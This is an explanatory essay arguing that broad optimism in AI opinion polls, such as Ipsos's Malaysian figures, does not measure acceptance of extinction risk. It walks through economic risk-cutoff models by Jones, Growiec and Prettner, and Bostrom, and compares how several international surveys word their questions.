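# Does general optimism about AI imply acceptance of catastrophe risk?

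## Two quantities that are easily confused

In opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI), people in much of Asia and Latin America tend to expect more good than harm from it, while people in Europe and North America are more often nervous. Economists have begun to model advanced AI as a gamble that could bring much faster growth or longer lives but could also kill everyone. They calculate the highest chance of extinction at which the benefits would still be worth having. Anyone who applies these models to real populations has to know how people weigh that gamble. When most people in a country tell pollsters that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks, they seem to be accepting the risks of building it.

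In March and April 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries for its yearly AI Monitor. Malay Mail (2026) reported that 70% of the Malaysian respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with an average of 55% across all the countries, and described Malaysians as "broadly optimistic" about AI. This does not show that Malaysians would accept a real chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits, because the statement respondents agreed with did not mention catastrophe or give a probability.

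The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards, because extra income is worth more to people who have little. Several of the countries with the most favourable polls on AI are much poorer than the United States, but this pattern would confirm his theory only if a favourable answer measured willingness to take that gamble.

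### Four things to keep apart

General optimism, meaning favourable answers to broad survey questions like the one in Malaysia, can reflect several beliefs and feelings. The table separates three of them from the risk cutoff, the quantity that the economic models require.

| Quantity | A question that would measure it | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | If AI goes well, how much richer or healthier will it make people? | An amount, such as extra income or extra years of life |
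| Perceived risk | How likely is it that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss? | A probability |
| Feeling about AI products | Do products and services that use AI make you excited? Do they make you nervous? | Agreement or disagreement |
| Risk cutoff | What is the highest one-time chance of extinction at which you would still take this benefit? | A probability, for one stated benefit |

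Perceived risk and the risk cutoff are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. Perceived risk is how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is, and the cutoff is the highest probability they would accept. For example, a woman might think the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million and refuse anything above one in a thousand, while her neighbour thinks the chance is one in ten and would accept up to one in five. Both favour going ahead, and both could truthfully tell Ipsos that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, although his cutoff is 200 times hers.

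Liking AI products is also different from expecting large benefits for society. According to Malay Mail, 82% of Malaysians said AI tools had saved them time at work, but they were less certain that AI would improve the job market or the national economy. This difference matters because economic growth is one of the main benefits in the models.

People's views of the dangers of AI do not settle what they will support. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. They measured perceived benefits and perceived risks with separate sets of questions because the two "need not be opposite ends of a single scale". They expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less willing to see armies use it, but these people were slightly more willing. One explanation the researchers offer is that some people fear AI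 because they think it is powerful, and for the same reason think their own country cannot do without it. Another is that a high risk score partly reflects how important people think AI is. The survey does not show which explanation is right, and military AI is a very different subject from human extinction, but on this evidence it would be unsafe to infer acceptance from perceived risk.

### The hopeful patient

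A more familiar case is a woman about to have a knee operation. She expects to walk without pain afterwards, she believes that very few people die from the operation, and she likes her surgeon. Her family knows all of this, but without asking her they could not say whether she would go ahead if the chance of dying were 1%, or 5%, because she formed her hopes while thinking that the chance was close to zero.

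Medical researchers do ask such questions. One classical method is the standard gamble, which *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* explains for breast reconstruction. The interviewer offers the patient a choice between a middling result for certain and a gamble that gives either the best result or the worst, which in many versions is death. At first the gamble is sure to end well. The interviewer then lowers the odds of the best result step by step until the patient prefers the certain result. The odds at which she switches show how much risk she would take to get the best result.

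Patients with the same disease can answer such questions very differently. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* (Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2025) covers 176 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who each made eight choices between pairs of hypothetical treatments that differed in their benefits and risk of death. In the analysis, 65% of the patients traded risk against benefit. For two more years without a relapse, this group would accept up to an 8% chance of dying from the treatment, provided it carried no risk of certain other severe complications. Another 28% would accept no increase in the risk of early death, whatever the benefit, though the researchers acknowledge that some of them may have picked the safer option to save effort. Even so, a poll showing that most of these patients felt hopeful about new treatments could not have revealed this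 difference.

A general taste for risk is also a poor substitute. In *Risk taking propensity*, a study of bowel surgery, surgeons scored 26.8 on an index of risk taking and patients scored 20.0, on a scale from 12 to 60. Both groups were also asked whether they would gamble part of their remaining life expectancy to avoid a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Surgeons were somewhat more likely to gamble (45% against 38%), but those who would gamble would risk only 4.9% of their remaining life expectancy, compared with 31.7% for the patients who would gamble. These figures are rough because they come from nine surgeons and 38 patients, but using the index to predict the size of the stakes would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

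### Extinction, expected utility and the risk cutoff

The patient risks only her own life. Catastrophe risk is the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss, which would affect everyone, including people who never wanted the benefit. The idea reached a wide audience in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

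Unemployment, fraud and biased decisions can be serious, but they are lesser harms in this sense because a society can suffer them and later recover. Surveys often call both kinds of harm "risk". Jungherr and colleagues, for example, asked about job losses, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity, and combined the answers into one score. A respondent who worries mostly about jobs can therefore get a fairly high score.

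Economists usually analyse gambles of this kind with expected utility. They rate how good each outcome is as a number, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Suppose a person rates a future without advanced AI at 100, a future with it at 125, and extinction at 0. If AI carries a 10% chance of extinction, choosing AI is worth 0.9 × 125 = 112.5, which is more than 100. At a 20% chance, it is worth 0.8 × 125 = 100, and the person has no reason to prefer either option. This person's risk cutoff, which Jones writes as δ*, is 20%.

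Suppose somebody else rates the future with AI at 102. The same arithmetic gives a cutoff of about 2%. Both people would give the favourable answer in a poll because both think AI would make the world better, but their cutoffs differ because they disagree about how much better. Neither cutoff depends on how likely extinction is. Each person considers that likelihood only afterwards, when comparing the cutoff with the risk they believe is real.

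Jones gets his cutoffs from formulas for income growth and length of life. He notes that he simplifies by treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the death of 10% of the population, since each person faces a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He writes that many people feel extinction is worse than that, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs. For the same reason, a cancer patient who accepts an 8% risk of her own death has not accepted an 8% risk of human extinction.

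### What a survey question measures

Survey researchers use the word *construct* for what a question is meant to measure, such as optimism, trust or fear. Readers can mistake what a question measures for something else. For example, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports an earlier round of the Ipsos question about products and services under the heading "AI optimism is rising". Optimism suggests a forecast about where the technology is going, but the respondents were judging products and services, and many probably had in mind the chatbots and apps they already use.

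The answer scale also affects the result. In the survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". People who see both great promise and great danger have to choose a point near the middle, as do people who expect little of either. Asking about benefits and risks separately shows how common mixed feelings are. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), about 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and about 70% felt worried about their potential risks. Since those shares total 147%, at least 47% of respondents must have felt both. The same respondents averaged 56.7 on a single slider from 0 (more harms) to 100 (more benefits), which looks like mild approval and does not show how many were worried.

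Malaysia shows the same mixture. There, 53% of people said that AI products and services make them nervous, according to the 32-country results in Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of the AI Monitor. At least 23% must therefore have been nervous while also thinking that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Poll results also depend on who answers. For a cross-national online poll, a company such as Ipsos invites people from a panel recruited in advance and rewards them with points for completing surveys. Jungherr and colleagues used an Ipsos panel for their study. Ipsos set quotas for age, gender and region so that each national sample resembled the country's internet users. Its translators turned the German questionnaire into English, and then translated the English version into the other languages. Software removed respondents who rushed through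 the questions or ticked the same answer all the way down a grid, and in total the checks excluded more than 1,600 people.

Quotas cannot bring people who are offline into an online poll. Ipsos interviewed 500 adults in Malaysia, and it warns that its samples there and in several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. If the 500 had been chosen at random, the 70% figure would have a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. The lack of rural and poorer Malaysians could add to that error, and we can't tell from the poll in which direction. Pew Research Center, by contrast, used nationally representative samples for its 2025 survey of AI attitudes in 25 countries, and interviewed people by phone in many of them.

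Polls of the same region can also give very different results. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia*, which draws on the 2024 World Risk Poll, reports that only 36% of men and 30% of women in Southeast Asia were optimistic about AI. The two polls come from different years and reached different people, so the gap has no single obvious cause. But if general optimism in a region can be 70% or 33% depending on the poll, it is an unreliable basis for estimating anything else.

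### Why the difference matters

In *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?*, the Washington think tank CSIS uses these figures to draw a policy conclusion. It compares optimism about AI products in emerging economies with those countries' lower readiness to adopt AI, and sees a possible "golden opportunity" for American partnerships and exports. That is a fairly modest inference, since people who like AI products may well buy more of them. The same answers would give much weaker support to a conclusion about extinction.

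It would also matter politically. Jungherr and colleagues name the United States and China as the central sites of frontier AI development, so most of the countries with favourable polls have little say in how companies build the most advanced systems. Their people would still die with everyone else if those systems caused human extinction. An analyst who inferred from the 70% figure that Malaysians have a high risk cutoff would in effect be recording their consent to a gamble that others take on their behalf. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that entrepreneurs who design AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person does.

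The error would be larger in a cutoff calculated for the whole world. China, India and Indonesia were the three most favourable countries in the 2026 Ipsos poll, and more than a third of humanity lives there. If a planner counted every person equally and treated favourable answers as willingness to accept risk, those three countries would sharply raise the world figure, although nobody had asked their people what chance of extinction they would accept.

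People who view AI unfavourably would not necessarily refuse all risk from it, either. Only 38% of Americans told Ipsos that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, but someone who sees little use in today's chatbots might still accept a small chance of disaster for a cure for cancer.

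## What growth-versus-extinction models need to know about people

Calculating a risk cutoff requires estimating how good the future would be without advanced AI and how good it would be with AI if nothing went wrong. Economists can forecast how fast incomes might grow in each case, but how much that growth would improve lives depends on what people value.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption per person (average yearly spending on goods and services) grows by 2% a year. With AI, it grows by 10% a year or more, but at adoption there is a one-time chance, δ, that every human dies. The planner adds up everyone's wellbeing in every future year and picks the option with the higher expected total.

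### How much extra consumption is worth

The planner needs a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into a number for how good a year of life is. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption and γ (gamma) is risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1, by three quarters if γ is 2, and by seven eighths if γ is 3. Economists call γ risk aversion because a person with a high γ turns down most bets, since they would lose much more well-being by losing than they would gain by winning.

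Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. A year of life must then have utility above zero, or people would rather be dead, and the constant ū ensures that it does. To find the size of ū, he uses the value of a year of life relative to consumption, v(c), which is utility divided by the product of consumption and the utility of one more unit of consumption. For the United States, he puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is about 6, meaning that an average American values a year of life about as much as six years of consumption.

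If US consumption today is set to 1 and γ is 2, then ū must be 7, so u(c) = 7 − 1/c. An average American has a utility of 6. Doubling their consumption raises it to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7. The average American is already at six sevenths of the maximum, so AI can add little to their utility through income alone. If γ is exactly 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no maximum.

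### From utility to a risk cutoff

Jones writes U for the total of everybody's utility over the whole future. The planner should adopt AI if the one-time risk δ is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

This is the same calculation as in the earlier example, where futures rated 100 and 125 gave a cutoff of 20%. Jones discounts later years at 1% a year for impatience (after allowing for births) plus 1% a year for mortality. If γ is 2, the discounted total for each person alive at the start is 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

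The table gives his cutoffs for four versions of the benefit. In the cases with halved mortality, the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Benefit if AI goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
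| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Raising γ from about 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk for 10% growth alone from roughly one in three to one in twenty. Replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption matters much less once γ is 2, because utility is already close to its maximum. If γ is 1 or lower, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

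Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore have very different cutoffs. Studying AI more closely can't settle the difference, because γ is a property of the people.

### Why longer lives move the cutoff so much

When γ is 2, halving mortality raises the cutoff for 10% growth from 4.9% to 29.0%. Extra income can only bring a year's utility closer to 7, while each extra year of life adds as much as 7. In the planner's sum, income alone could never raise the total above 350, but 10% growth with mortality halved gives 458. Longer lives account for most of the increase in the cutoff. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the same formulas would give a cutoff of about 26%.

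Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change a person's chance of being alive. A person has a 55% chance of surviving the next 60 years at a death rate of 1% a year, and a 74% chance at 0.5%. That gain of 19 percentage points is much larger than a one-time extinction risk of a few percent.

Patience can raise or lower the cutoff, depending on what people would get for taking the risk. Jones repeats the infinite-consumption case with a planner who gives much more weight to the future. With γ at 2 and no change in mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. With mortality halved, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would also live longer.

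In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further. He counts only people alive now and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI could hold their death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then raise their average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the same arithmetic would put the threshold at 33%.

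Life expectancy is a poor guide to what people would accept, because few people value their thousandth year as much as their next one. Bostrom points out that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In later versions of his model, each extra year is worth less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26 that he describes as typical of research in health economics. That still implies a high tolerance for risk, since someone with this curvature who cared only about years of life, and did not discount later ones, would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. By contrast, more than a quarter of the cancer patients in the earlier study would accept no added risk of early death. No value of γ in Jones's formula describes these patients, because the formula gives a cutoff above zero whenever the benefit is positive.

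### Why poorer people might accept more risk

For infinite consumption without any change in mortality, Jones reduces the cutoff to a short formula:

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ−1)g₀ / (ρ−b+m))

The left-hand fraction measures how far people are from maximum utility. The right-hand fraction accounts for people getting richer even without AI. In it, g₀ is growth without AI, ρ is impatience, b is the birth rate and m is mortality. For an average American with γ at 2, v is 6, so the left-hand fraction is 1/7. Growth of 2% divided by a discount rate of 2% is 1, so the right-hand fraction is 1/2. The cutoff is their product, 1/14, or 7.1%.

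Somebody who consumes half as much has a utility of 7 − 1/0.5 = 5, and the value of a year of life falls to 2.5 years of their own consumption. The left-hand fraction becomes 1/3.5 and the cutoff becomes 1/7, or 14.3%. The same prize is worth twice the risk to this person because their utility can rise from 5 to 7, while the American's can rise only from 6 to 7. The model therefore predicts that people in poorer countries, and poorer people in rich ones, will accept more risk from AI.

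A simpler version of Jones's model gives the same prediction. In this version, society faces a risk of extinction every year it uses AI, and the planner should continue as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is higher than v(c). With 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the ratio is 5. An average American, with v at 6, should stop at once, while the person with half the consumption should continue until their consumption is much closer to the American's. If the yearly risk were 1%, the ratio would be 10 and both should continue, though with γ at 2 the American should stop after about four and a half years, having taken a total risk of 4%.

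The strength of the prediction depends on γ. Halving consumption doubles the infinite-consumption cutoff if γ is 2 and quadruples it if γ is 3, from 2.6% to 10.3%, but hardly changes it if γ is close to 1. Differences in γ between people can also outweigh differences in income. An average American with a γ of 1.5 would have a cutoff of 16.7%, higher than the 14.3% cutoff of someone half as rich with a γ of 2. If people in one country are more cautious than people in another, we can't rank their cutoffs from income alone.

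People who expect to become much richer without AI have less reason to gamble on it, and many poorer countries are growing faster than the United States. If the person with half of US consumption could count on permanent 5% growth, their cutoff would fall from 14.3% to 8.2%, only slightly above the American's. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden 2024), which extends Jones's work, also finds that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risk, as does the option of pausing to make AI safer.

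The formula also gives implausible results for the very poor. With γ at 2, it assigns negative utility to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly don't think they would be better off dead. The problem arises because ū is fitted to Americans and then applied to everyone. The value of 2.5 for a person with half of US consumption also comes from this formula, and Jones did not measure it in a poorer country.

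Bostrom reaches a similar prediction through a different argument. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough to benefit from a safer, later launch. Preferences about timing would then differ within countries as much as between them. The effect of age could also work against Jones's prediction, since many poorer countries have young populations.

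### The price of a year of life

Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life comes from the value of a statistical life, which US government agencies use to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. They put it at about $10 million, and Jones spreads this over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. Economists estimate the $10 million mostly from wages. Suppose workers in a dangerous job face an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year and earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers in safe jobs. Ten thousand of them together receive an extra $10 million a year for one extra expected death. What people pay for safer cars and other safety products gives similar evidence.

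This evidence comes from real choices, so it is better than a guess, but those choices involve tiny risks. A 5% chance of death is 500 times larger than 1 in 10,000, and a worker who accepts $1,000 for the small risk would not necessarily accept $500,000 for the large one. The result also depends on how one measures consumption. Jones's later work uses $56,000 per person for the United States instead of $40,000. Dividing $250,000 by that figure makes v about 4.5, and the infinite-consumption cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 7.1% to about 9%.

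The value of life accounts for much of the gap between Jones's results and those of Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner. The 2026 revision of their paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, uses a baseline γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and growth that rises from 1.75% to 30% a year if AI goes well. Under these assumptions, their planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28%. That limit would be 45% with γ at 1 and about 1 in 87,000 with γ at 2.

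Jones's cutoffs at similar values of γ are far higher, even though his planner gets slower growth in return. The difference arises mainly because the two models set zero utility at different points. Jones fits his utility function to the $10 million value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for a person at a minimum subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using 6 in their calculation, with their growth and discount rates unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. Evidence from wages supports a number much closer to 6, so the very low cutoffs are less well founded than Growiec and Prettner suggest when they call them realistic.

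Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI. With γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sounds less extreme given that, in an economy growing at 30% a year, people left with an eighth of their consumption would be back at the starting level in about seven years. With a higher γ, the planner would give up nearly everything.

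Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks a similar question and gets smaller but still very large amounts. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's income per person. He assumes that AI brings a 1% extinction risk after ten years and that spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income on safety each year. The share falls to 8.3% if a life is valued at $5 million and rises to 20.2% at $15 million. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1%, although the best amount was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

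These amounts measure something different from the cutoff. A person could want governments to spend heavily on making AI safer and still want AI developed, and Jones's spending model assumes that somebody will develop it. But both the amounts and the cutoff depend on how much a person values staying alive.

### Extinction and the death of individuals

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as only as bad as the death of 10% of humanity, a simplification he acknowledges many people reject. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could still have children, remember those who died and carry on with what they had cared about, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

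In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish the risk of individual death from the risk of human extinction. Somebody who cares only about their own life discounts the future in the same way for both. Somebody who also cares about their descendants can offset the risk of individual death by having children, because the family continues after each member dies, but having children gives no protection against extinction. In a family where births exactly replace deaths, individual mortality drops out of the calculation and only extinction still threatens the family's future.

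How much this would lower the cutoff depends on how much worse people think extinction is. In Jones's case of 10% growth with γ at 2, the future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the planner values extinction at zero. Someone who thinks losing all of humanity would be twice as great a loss as the planner assumes would value extinction at −325. Their cutoff would be 2.5%, compared with the planner's 4.9%. With mortality halved, it would be 17% instead of 29%. Someone who cares even more about humanity's future would accept even less risk. Wages in dangerous jobs can't be used to measure how much people care about humanity's survival, because no worker's decision to take a dangerous job affects it.

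How much people care about future generations also affects the spending calculation. Jones's baseline gives those generations no value. When he counts one future generation the size of today's population, the best share of national income to spend on safety nearly doubles, to 29.5%.

### Whose gains, and compared with what

Jones's model gives everyone average consumption, but the owners of AI companies might collect most of the gains while other people lose their jobs. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers households that cannot buy shares in the most important AI firms, and whose consumption could fall even if AI made the economy much larger. A sufficiently risk-averse household in this position would rationally vote against advanced AI, but it would gain from AI if it could insure itself by buying those shares. In Jones's model a high γ makes people unwilling to risk their lives for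 money, while here it makes them unwilling to risk becoming poorer. This second effect could matter a good deal in countries where few people own any part of the leading AI firms.

A cutoff also depends on how dangerous the world would be without AI. In Jones's model, that world has no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if any dangerous technology already exists, halting technological development still leaves some risk. New technology may protect against old dangers, and richer societies can spend more on safety. Someone who believes that nuclear war or engineered diseases are likely, and that AI could help prevent them, may therefore accept more risk from AI than someone with the same preferences who thinks the world is safe.

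*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) avoids putting a value on catastrophe. It models an AI company that has to divide its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger systems. In the main scenario, doing safety research first reduces the chance of an irreversible loss of human control from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan does not convert one figure into the other, so he does not have to assume a γ or a value of life. A government choosing between the two plans would still need to know how its citizens weigh the reduction in risk against the lost services.

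### What only people can supply

Some inputs to a cutoff are forecasts of how much AI would raise growth, how much it would reduce mortality, and how fast incomes would grow without it. Experts may be wrong about all of these, but they are factual questions, while the remaining inputs are preferences.

- **Risk aversion, γ.** Jones assumes values of 1.01, 2 and 3. Growiec and Prettner choose 1.5 in light of studies of individual behaviour, and they warn that caution about money may not carry over to caution about extinction.
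- **The value of a year of life, v(c).** Jones takes the US figure from the value of a statistical life, which rests on wage and safety data about small risks. For people richer or poorer than the average American he extends it with the utility formula.
- **Impatience, ρ.** Modellers assume it. Jones uses 1% a year after allowing for births, and Growiec and Prettner use 3% in their baseline.
- **The value of very long lives.** Jones assumes that each added year is worth as much as any other year with the same consumption, apart from discounting. Bostrom borrows his curvature of 0.26 from health economics, where researchers ask people about much shorter gains than 1,400 years.
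- **How much worse extinction is than the same risk of one's own death.** Jones assumes that it is no worse, and no wage data could correct him.
- **The weight of future generations.** Jones's planner counts people not yet born, while his spending model leaves them out of the baseline. Both are assumptions.
- **Fairness.** People may care who receives the gains, and whether those who would bear the risk agreed to it. Jones's formulas leave this out.
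- **Willingness to trade at all.** Every model here assumes that a large enough benefit can justify some risk of extinction. Some people may refuse any such exchange.

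## What the global polls ask

The large international polls on AI do not measure any of these preferences. Most of their questions cover how people feel about AI or whether they expect it to do more good than harm. Some of the answers could help estimate other inputs, such as the benefit people expect, depending on the question's wording and who was polled.

### "Products and services using AI"

Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. *The British reserve* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that agreement in Great Britain fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, level with the United States and well below the average of 55%.

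Other questions in the survey also suggest that "products and services using AI" means today's consumer tools. Ipsos asked whether AI tools had saved people time at work, whether they trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, and whether they would trust a chatbot less if advertisers influenced its answers. Few people answering such questions would have in mind the AI in the economic models, which could raise growth to 10% a year or halve death rates.

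People's opinions of one use of AI often don't carry over to another. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries that asked about specific uses. Across these countries, 57% of adults were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. Americans were more worried than average about driverless cars but close to the average on robotic surgery. If people judge cars and surgery separately, their opinion of today's chatbots is weak evidence of what they would think of a far more powerful and dangerous system.

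The statement also doesn't mention how large the benefits and drawbacks are. "More benefits than drawbacks" can mean a longer list of good things than bad ones. For example, a man might think AI saves him time, translates well and helps his children with homework, but also spreads false news and puts people out of work. He could agree with the statement because he counts three benefits and two drawbacks, without deciding how much any of them matters. The statement doesn't mention probability either. People usually use "drawback" for a flaw a product already has, like a short battery life, and few would use it for a small chance that everyone dies.

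Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness in separate questions, so respondents can say yes to both. On average, 51% said that AI products and services make them excited, and 50% said they make them nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that in many cases the same people feel both. Some of them may have mixed feelings, and others may tend to agree with any statement, a response style more common in some countries than in others. A high score for excitement therefore doesn't show that a country is relaxed about AI.

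A few Ipsos questions come closer to the benefits in the models, such as whether AI will make the national economy better or worse over the next three to five years. Only 18% of Britons expected it to make the economy better, and 14% expected it to improve the job market, while 56% thought the job market would get worse. These answers give the direction of the expected change but not its size. Someone who thinks AI will add a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth would give the same answer as someone who expects growth of 10%. Ipsos also found that 66% of people across the 32 countries expect AI to have a greater impact on their daily lives in the next three to five years, but that impact could be good or bad.

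### One question with a middle answer

Pew Research Center asks about excitement and concern in one question. In 2025, it asked people in 25 countries how the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. They could say they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) puts the sample outside the United States at 28,333 people.

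Pew's results look very different from Ipsos's. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), the share who were more excited than concerned ranged from 29% in Israel to 9% in Canada. The share who were more concerned than excited ranged from 50% in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea. Excitement was more common than concern only in Israel and South Korea. In 18 of the 25 countries, the most common answer was the middle one.

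Indonesia is among the three most favourable countries in the Ipsos poll, but only 14% of Indonesians told Pew that they were more excited than concerned, about the same as in Britain (13%). In Brazil, 10% were more excited than concerned and 48% were more concerned than excited, almost the same as in the United States. Pew's data therefore show a much weaker contrast between a hopeful Asia and Latin America and a nervous West. The two polls differ in wording, answer options, samples and dates, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the discrepancy.

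Polls that ask different questions can still lead to the same conclusion. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys of Americans. The share with a positive view was smaller when the pollster offered a middle answer, and it was only 9% in both the Pew and Gallup surveys. But all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. This suggests that such polls can show fairly reliably which way a country leans, although the exact percentages depend on the question.

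Pew's survey also shows how little some respondents knew about AI. Before asking about feelings, interviewers described AI as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard or read about it. In Indonesia 43% had heard nothing, and in Kenya 49%, compared with 5% in the United States. Yet only 5% of Indonesians and 10% of Kenyans gave no answer to the next question, about their feelings. At least 38% of the Indonesian respondents therefore described their feelings about a technology they had heard nothing about before the interview. Their answers are probably sincere reactions to a one-sentence description, but they aren't good evidence of a considered view of AI, let alone a view about catastrophe.

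Pew then asked how much people trusted several governments to regulate AI effectively. The share who trusted their own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. People who trust their government to regulate AI may think an AI disaster is less likely, but Pew did not ask how likely they thought one was.

A newer Pew survey covers 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that awareness of AI is growing and that concern has grown in some places. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The question about jobs is relevant to the benefit side of the models, since people who expect to lose their jobs may doubt that they would benefit from growth.

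Five days after Pew released these results, Gallup published a survey, also of 37 countries, with much more cheerful headline results. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across the countries as a whole, despite high levels of worry in the West. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The two polls' headlines are compatible, because people can feel positive about AI and still expect it to reduce the number of jobs. But a reader who saw only one of the polls could easily get the wrong impression of world opinion.

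### Accepting AI and expecting it to help

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest international studies, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and found that 72% of people "accept" the use of AI, with 84% doing so in emerging economies and 65% in advanced ones. The word "accept" also appears in discussions of the economic models.

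People can accept the use of AI without accepting a chance of catastrophe. Respondents' widespread concerns were about cybersecurity, privacy, misinformation, loss of human connection, job losses and loss of skills, all harms that a society could survive. In the same study, 54% of people were wary about trusting AI and 72% accepted it, so at least 26% were both wary and accepting. Many of these people may accept AI because it is useful to them or because it is already everywhere, and we can't infer from either reason what risk they would take.

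Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, and opinion in advanced economies was divided. "Risks" is slightly better here than "drawbacks" because it suggests that something might go wrong. But respondents still had to decide which risks to consider, how likely they were and how bad they would be.

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, covers a longer period. It asks whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In the 2021 wording, interviewers described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own. If respondents asked what that meant, interviewers told them to answer according to their own understanding.

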